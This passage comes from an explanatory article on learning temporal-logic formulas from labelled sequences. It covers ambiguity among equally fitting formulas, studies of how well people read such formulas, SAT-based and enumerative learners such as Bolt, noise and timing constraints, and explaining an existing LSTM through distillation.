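|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22, 25, 24 | normal | accept | accept |
| 2 | 24, 26, 23 | normal | accept | accept |
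| 3 | 25, 33, 38 | faulty | reject | reject |
| 4 | 26, 35, 41 | faulty | reject | reject |
| new | 25, 33, 27 | unknown | reject | accept |

Both formulas classify the four recorded runs correctly, but they give different answers for a run in which the train goes too fast and then slows down. The data don't favour either formula. They also don't determine the threshold in the first formula, since any limit above 26 and up to 38 gives the same four answers.

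Fronda and Abbas see this as a particular problem for temporal-logic formulas, because people learn them to find out why some behaviour counts as good. They argue that if many different formulas fit equally well, it is less reasonable to think of them as explanations. In their own ECG results, a formula that sets a lower limit on the change in heart rate and one that sets an upper limit have similar error rates. But formulas with equal error rates can also complement each other. The two best Lyft formulas misclassified different trajectories, and each captured part of the difference between the classes.

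Labelling the new run would rule out one of the two train formulas, and software can help find such test cases. *Teaching LTL and ω-Automata with Spot* (2026) describes an online tool that compares two formulas and returns a sequence that distinguishes them, if one exists. The tool treats basic statements as symbols that can be true or false at any step, so a person still has to check that a real train could produce the sequence.

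More labels cannot help if the signals don't include the real reason for the labels. In the train simulation, Fronda and Abbas labelled a run bad when they had disabled the brakes, but the network received only the speed. Even a perfect formula about speed would describe only an effect of the fault.

Learners often choose the shortest formula. Here that is "speed below 30 now", which ignores any earlier speeding. Fronda and Abbas suggest also considering how tight the limits are and whether the chosen signals make sense to someone who knows the subject. These criteria help a person choose a sensible formula, but they do not show which rule produced the labels.

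### What an exact formula is still good for

Anyone checking a classifier needs to know what it accepts, whatever the reason for the labels. If the railway uses "historically, speed below 30" as its alarm, a short proof shows that no accepted run ever reached 30. With "speed below 30 now", the same check fails because the alarm accepts a run that reached 80 and then slowed down. The engineer can find this fault by reading or checking the formula, without waiting for such a run.

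This use requires the formula to match the network exactly. If the two agreed on only 99.9% of tested runs, a proof about the formula would not rule out the network accepting a run at 80.

Fronda and Abbas have more ambitious uses in mind. Old systems often contain design decisions that nobody wrote down, and a formula learned from their behaviour could record those decisions. Engineers could then use it to check or design the next version, or treat it as a contract that other components rely on. These uses require the formula to be true of the system, which an exact match with the classifier does not establish. The best train formula misclassified 3% of the test runs. If any of those were normal runs, a train with working brakes sometimes violates the formula.

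### Can people use the formulas?

Researchers often call temporal-logic formulas interpretable without testing whether people can interpret them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called such formulas interpretable. None included a test in which people other than the authors interpreted the formulas.

Siu and colleagues then ran such a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant worked through 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without meeting a red player. In each case, participants saw the starting position and a formula of signal temporal logic that constrained blue's moves, and chose one of three answers:

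- Every plan that satisfies the formula wins.
- No plan can satisfy the formula.
- Some plan satisfies the formula but loses.

On average they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the formulas guaranteed a win, so a person who always answered that the formula guaranteed a win would have scored about 50%.

Participants usually recognised when a formula guaranteed a win, but they usually missed it when a formula allowed a loss, which is a dangerous kind of mistake. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

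The study presented formulas as raw symbols, as indented English and as decision trees. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English. Length and nesting had no significant effect either, although participants tended to make slightly more mistakes on more complex formulas. The formulas had 17 to 49 symbols and two to four levels of nesting, so the study does not show how well people handle a formula as short as "always, speed below 30".

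A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tried to improve people's judgements with active learning, a standard teaching method. Average accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between participants who had active learning, those who also had feedback, and those who had neither.

Smaller tasks are easier. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied how three classes of students (90, 57 and 11 people) and 29 researchers with prior experience used linear temporal logic. Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and decided whether a given sequence satisfied a formula. They made most of their errors when writing formulas. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the third task and found higher accuracy than in their own study, but that task involves one sequence at a time, whereas checking for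 safety requires considering every sequence that a formula allows.

The study by Greenman and colleagues began after two of them attended a talk in which the speaker introduced temporal logic with a mistake that nobody in the audience corrected. Mistakes also reach print. Ielo, Law and colleagues (2026), in *Towards ILP-based LTLf passive learning*, use the example of a conveyor belt. In a normal run the belt starts, then a sensor becomes active, then it detects a product, and finally the belt stops. In one faulty run the belt stops without a detection. Ielo and colleagues offer this formula:

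$$\text{belt\_start} \rightarrow (\text{sens\_active}\ \text{until}\ \text{prod\_det}) \wedge \text{eventually}\ \text{belt\_stop}.$$

By their definition of "until", the sensor has to be active at the first step, when the belt is only starting, so the formula rejects both normal runs in the example. Putting "next" in front of the "until" part corrects the formula.

Negations also make formulas harder to read. *Understanding Logical Expressions with Negations* (2024) tested 205 professional developers on logical expressions from program code. Reading times varied considerably between expressions of similar size. Expressions with more negations generally took longer, and double negations were especially troublesome. This is a reason to rewrite a formula such as "not once speed above 30" as "historically, speed at most 30" before showing it to anyone.

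Software can remove some redundant parts of a formula, and it cut NeuralLTLf's formulas from an average size of over three million to 17. But a program using only logical rules cannot remove "eventually, heart rate at least 19.7" from an ECG formula, because it takes medical knowledge to recognise that this is true of every living patient.

Presenting formulas better may help more than shortening them. In an experiment by Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 215 participants wrote rules for regulatory compliance, and the rules were more often correct when written with a catalogue of common patterns than directly in temporal logic. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes an interface that let people without training in logic ask temporal-logic queries about an agent's behaviour. They mostly understood the queries and the answers, although some had trouble with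 constraints.

### Searching for formulas without a network

Direct learners look for a formula that accepts every sequence in a positive set and rejects every sequence in a negative set. If the two sets share no sequence, such a formula always exists, because it can list the positive sequences in full. A list like this does not generalise to other sequences, so learners look for a short formula. For the conveyor belt, the shortest is "eventually, a product is detected".

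Finding the shortest formula is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. One approach uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical constraints. Neider and Roy explain how the method of Neider and Gavran applies it:

1. Start with formulas of size 1.
2. Introduce variables that describe an unknown formula of this size, such as which operator stands in each position.
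3. Introduce more variables that record whether each part of the formula holds at each step of each example.
4. Add constraints that link the two through the definitions of the operators, and require the formula to accept the positive examples and reject the negative ones.
5. If the solver finds suitable values, read the formula from them. Otherwise, increase the size by 1 and repeat.

The method has ruled out every smaller size by the time it succeeds, so its formula is the smallest possible.

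Enumerative learners build formulas directly, from small to large. They store each formula's truth values as a row of bits, so evaluating a new formula takes little computation. On the sequence *aabaa*, for example, the statement "a" has the bits 11011. Shifting them one place to the left and adding a 0 at the end gives 10110, the bits for "next a".

When two formulas produce the same bits on every example, the learner keeps only one of them. This saves a lot of work, but the learner does not report the formulas it discards, so a user who sees one short formula at the end cannot tell how many others fitted the examples equally well.

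Even with this saving, full enumeration becomes impractical not far beyond size 8. Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025), in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover*, find larger formulas with a tool called Bolt. It enumerates formulas up to size 8 and, if none fits, combines them using only "and" and "or". A combination that fits exists exactly when, for every pair of a positive and a negative example, some small formula accepts the positive one and rejects the negative one. Bolt keeps only the 100 most promising combinations of each size. If that search fails, it splits the examples into smaller groups, finds a formula for each group and joins the results.

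| Learner | Method | Guarantee when it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Neider and Gavran | SAT solver | fits every example, smallest possible |
| Scarlet | combines common patterns, such as "q, and later r" | fits every example, smallest of its restricted type |
| Bolt | enumeration, then "and" and "or" | fits every example |
| Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger | parallel enumeration on a graphics processor (GPU) | fits every example |
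| GLTLf and TLTLf | neural networks | none about fitting the examples |

Bathie and colleagues tested Bolt on 15,595 tasks with a limit of 60 seconds each. It solved 92% of them, compared with 74% for Scarlet, the previous leader among programs that run on ordinary processors. On average, Bolt's formulas were 1% longer than the shortest found by any tested tool, and Scarlet's were 15% longer. The GPU program cannot handle sequences of 64 steps or more, but it solved 99% of the 11,038 tasks with shorter sequences, compared with 93% for Bolt.

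The hardest tasks for Scarlet had one positive sequence and many negative ones that differed from it in only a few places. Scarlet solved 3 of these 500 tasks and Bolt solved 304. Ielo and colleagues report that a different technique, logic programming, was faster than solver-based methods on data about attacks on mobile networks.

### Noise, thresholds and timing

When some labels are wrong, a learner that has to fit every example must either find a formula that makes an exception for each wrong label or fail. Neider and Roy describe a remedy that uses MaxSAT, a variant of SAT with optional constraints. The rules for building a formula stay mandatory, but fitting each example becomes optional, and the solver fits as many as it can. This takes more computation, and in the tests of NeuralLTLf a solver of this kind found only very short formulas.

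Real-valued signals cause a different difficulty, because these learners need statements that are true or false at each step. Someone has to turn "speed" into statements such as "speed below 30" before the search begins. Four signals with 100 possible thresholds each give 400 statements, and therefore 160,000 formulas of the form "p until q" and 64 million of the form "(p until q) and r". A network doesn't need this list of statements because gradient descent adjusts the thresholds during training.

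A learner whose formulas ignore time cannot separate two sequences that differ only in timing. Ho, Krishna and Madnani (2026), in *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics*, give the example of a computer that runs two jobs. The first job takes 3.5 time units in the good sequence and 12.5 in the bad one, but both sequences contain the same events in the same order.

Their method looks for such pairs and adds a new true-or-false statement that separates them, such as "the job finishes within 5 time units". It then passes the sequences to an unmodified Bolt. Ho and colleagues prove that the method can always find a separating formula whenever some timed automaton (a finite automaton with clocks) can separate the examples. In the worst case, the running time of its first stage doubles with each additional basic statement. Different timing constraints can also explain the same examples,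 since any whole-number limit from 4 to 12 separates these two sequences.

A network is therefore unnecessary for short formulas over true-or-false signals. FERNN's results do not show that one is necessary for real-valued signals, because the enumerative method did at least as well on every dataset. TLINet provides better evidence for networks, since it learned nested formulas with time limits from noisy real-valued signals. Bolt's results do not apply to that case, because its tasks had no noise and no thresholds to find.

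### Explaining a network that already exists

FERNN and the direct learners explain labelled data. Suppose a hospital already uses an LSTM to detect irregular heart rhythms and wants to know what rule the LSTM follows. Training a FERNN on the same ECG recordings would produce a formula that describes the FERNN exactly. But the LSTM may follow a different rule, even if both networks have the same error rate.

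The hospital could instead distil the LSTM by training a new model on the LSTM's answers rather than the original labels. The formula would still be exact only for the new model. How closely it matched the LSTM would have to be measured, as with automata extracted from ordinary networks. Distillation would not preserve the LSTM's hidden states or its way of computing an answer, and it could not reproduce behaviour that the formula language cannot express, such as checking whether the number of 1s is even.

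It can also hide faults. The email-address LSTM that wrongly accepted 25.net had made no errors on its training and test strings. A formula distilled only from its answers to those strings need not reproduce the mistake, so someone reading the formula could wrongly conclude that the network rejects such strings.

Fronda and Abbas's experiment with continuous ECG labels resembles distillation, with a known formula in place of the existing network. That formula limited rises in heart rate, but FERNN learned a formula that limited falls. The two formulas had error rates of 0.069 and 0.103 against the true labels, so they disagreed on between 3% and 17% of the test traces. Fronda and Abbas did not report how often they agreed. FERNN could have represented the original formula exactly, so the difference came from training.

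The hospital could also replace the LSTM with the new network. The formula would then exactly describe the system in use, but the hospital would have to accept any loss of accuracy.

An existing network has an advantage over a fixed dataset because it can label any new sequence. If two formulas fit all the answers so far, the hospital can construct a sequence on which they differ and run the LSTM on it to eliminate at least one. LEXR works similarly, but uses random sequences and a solver in place of a formula-shaped network. Repeated tests can rule out many wrong formulas, but they cannot prove that the remaining one matches the LSTM on recordings of every length.
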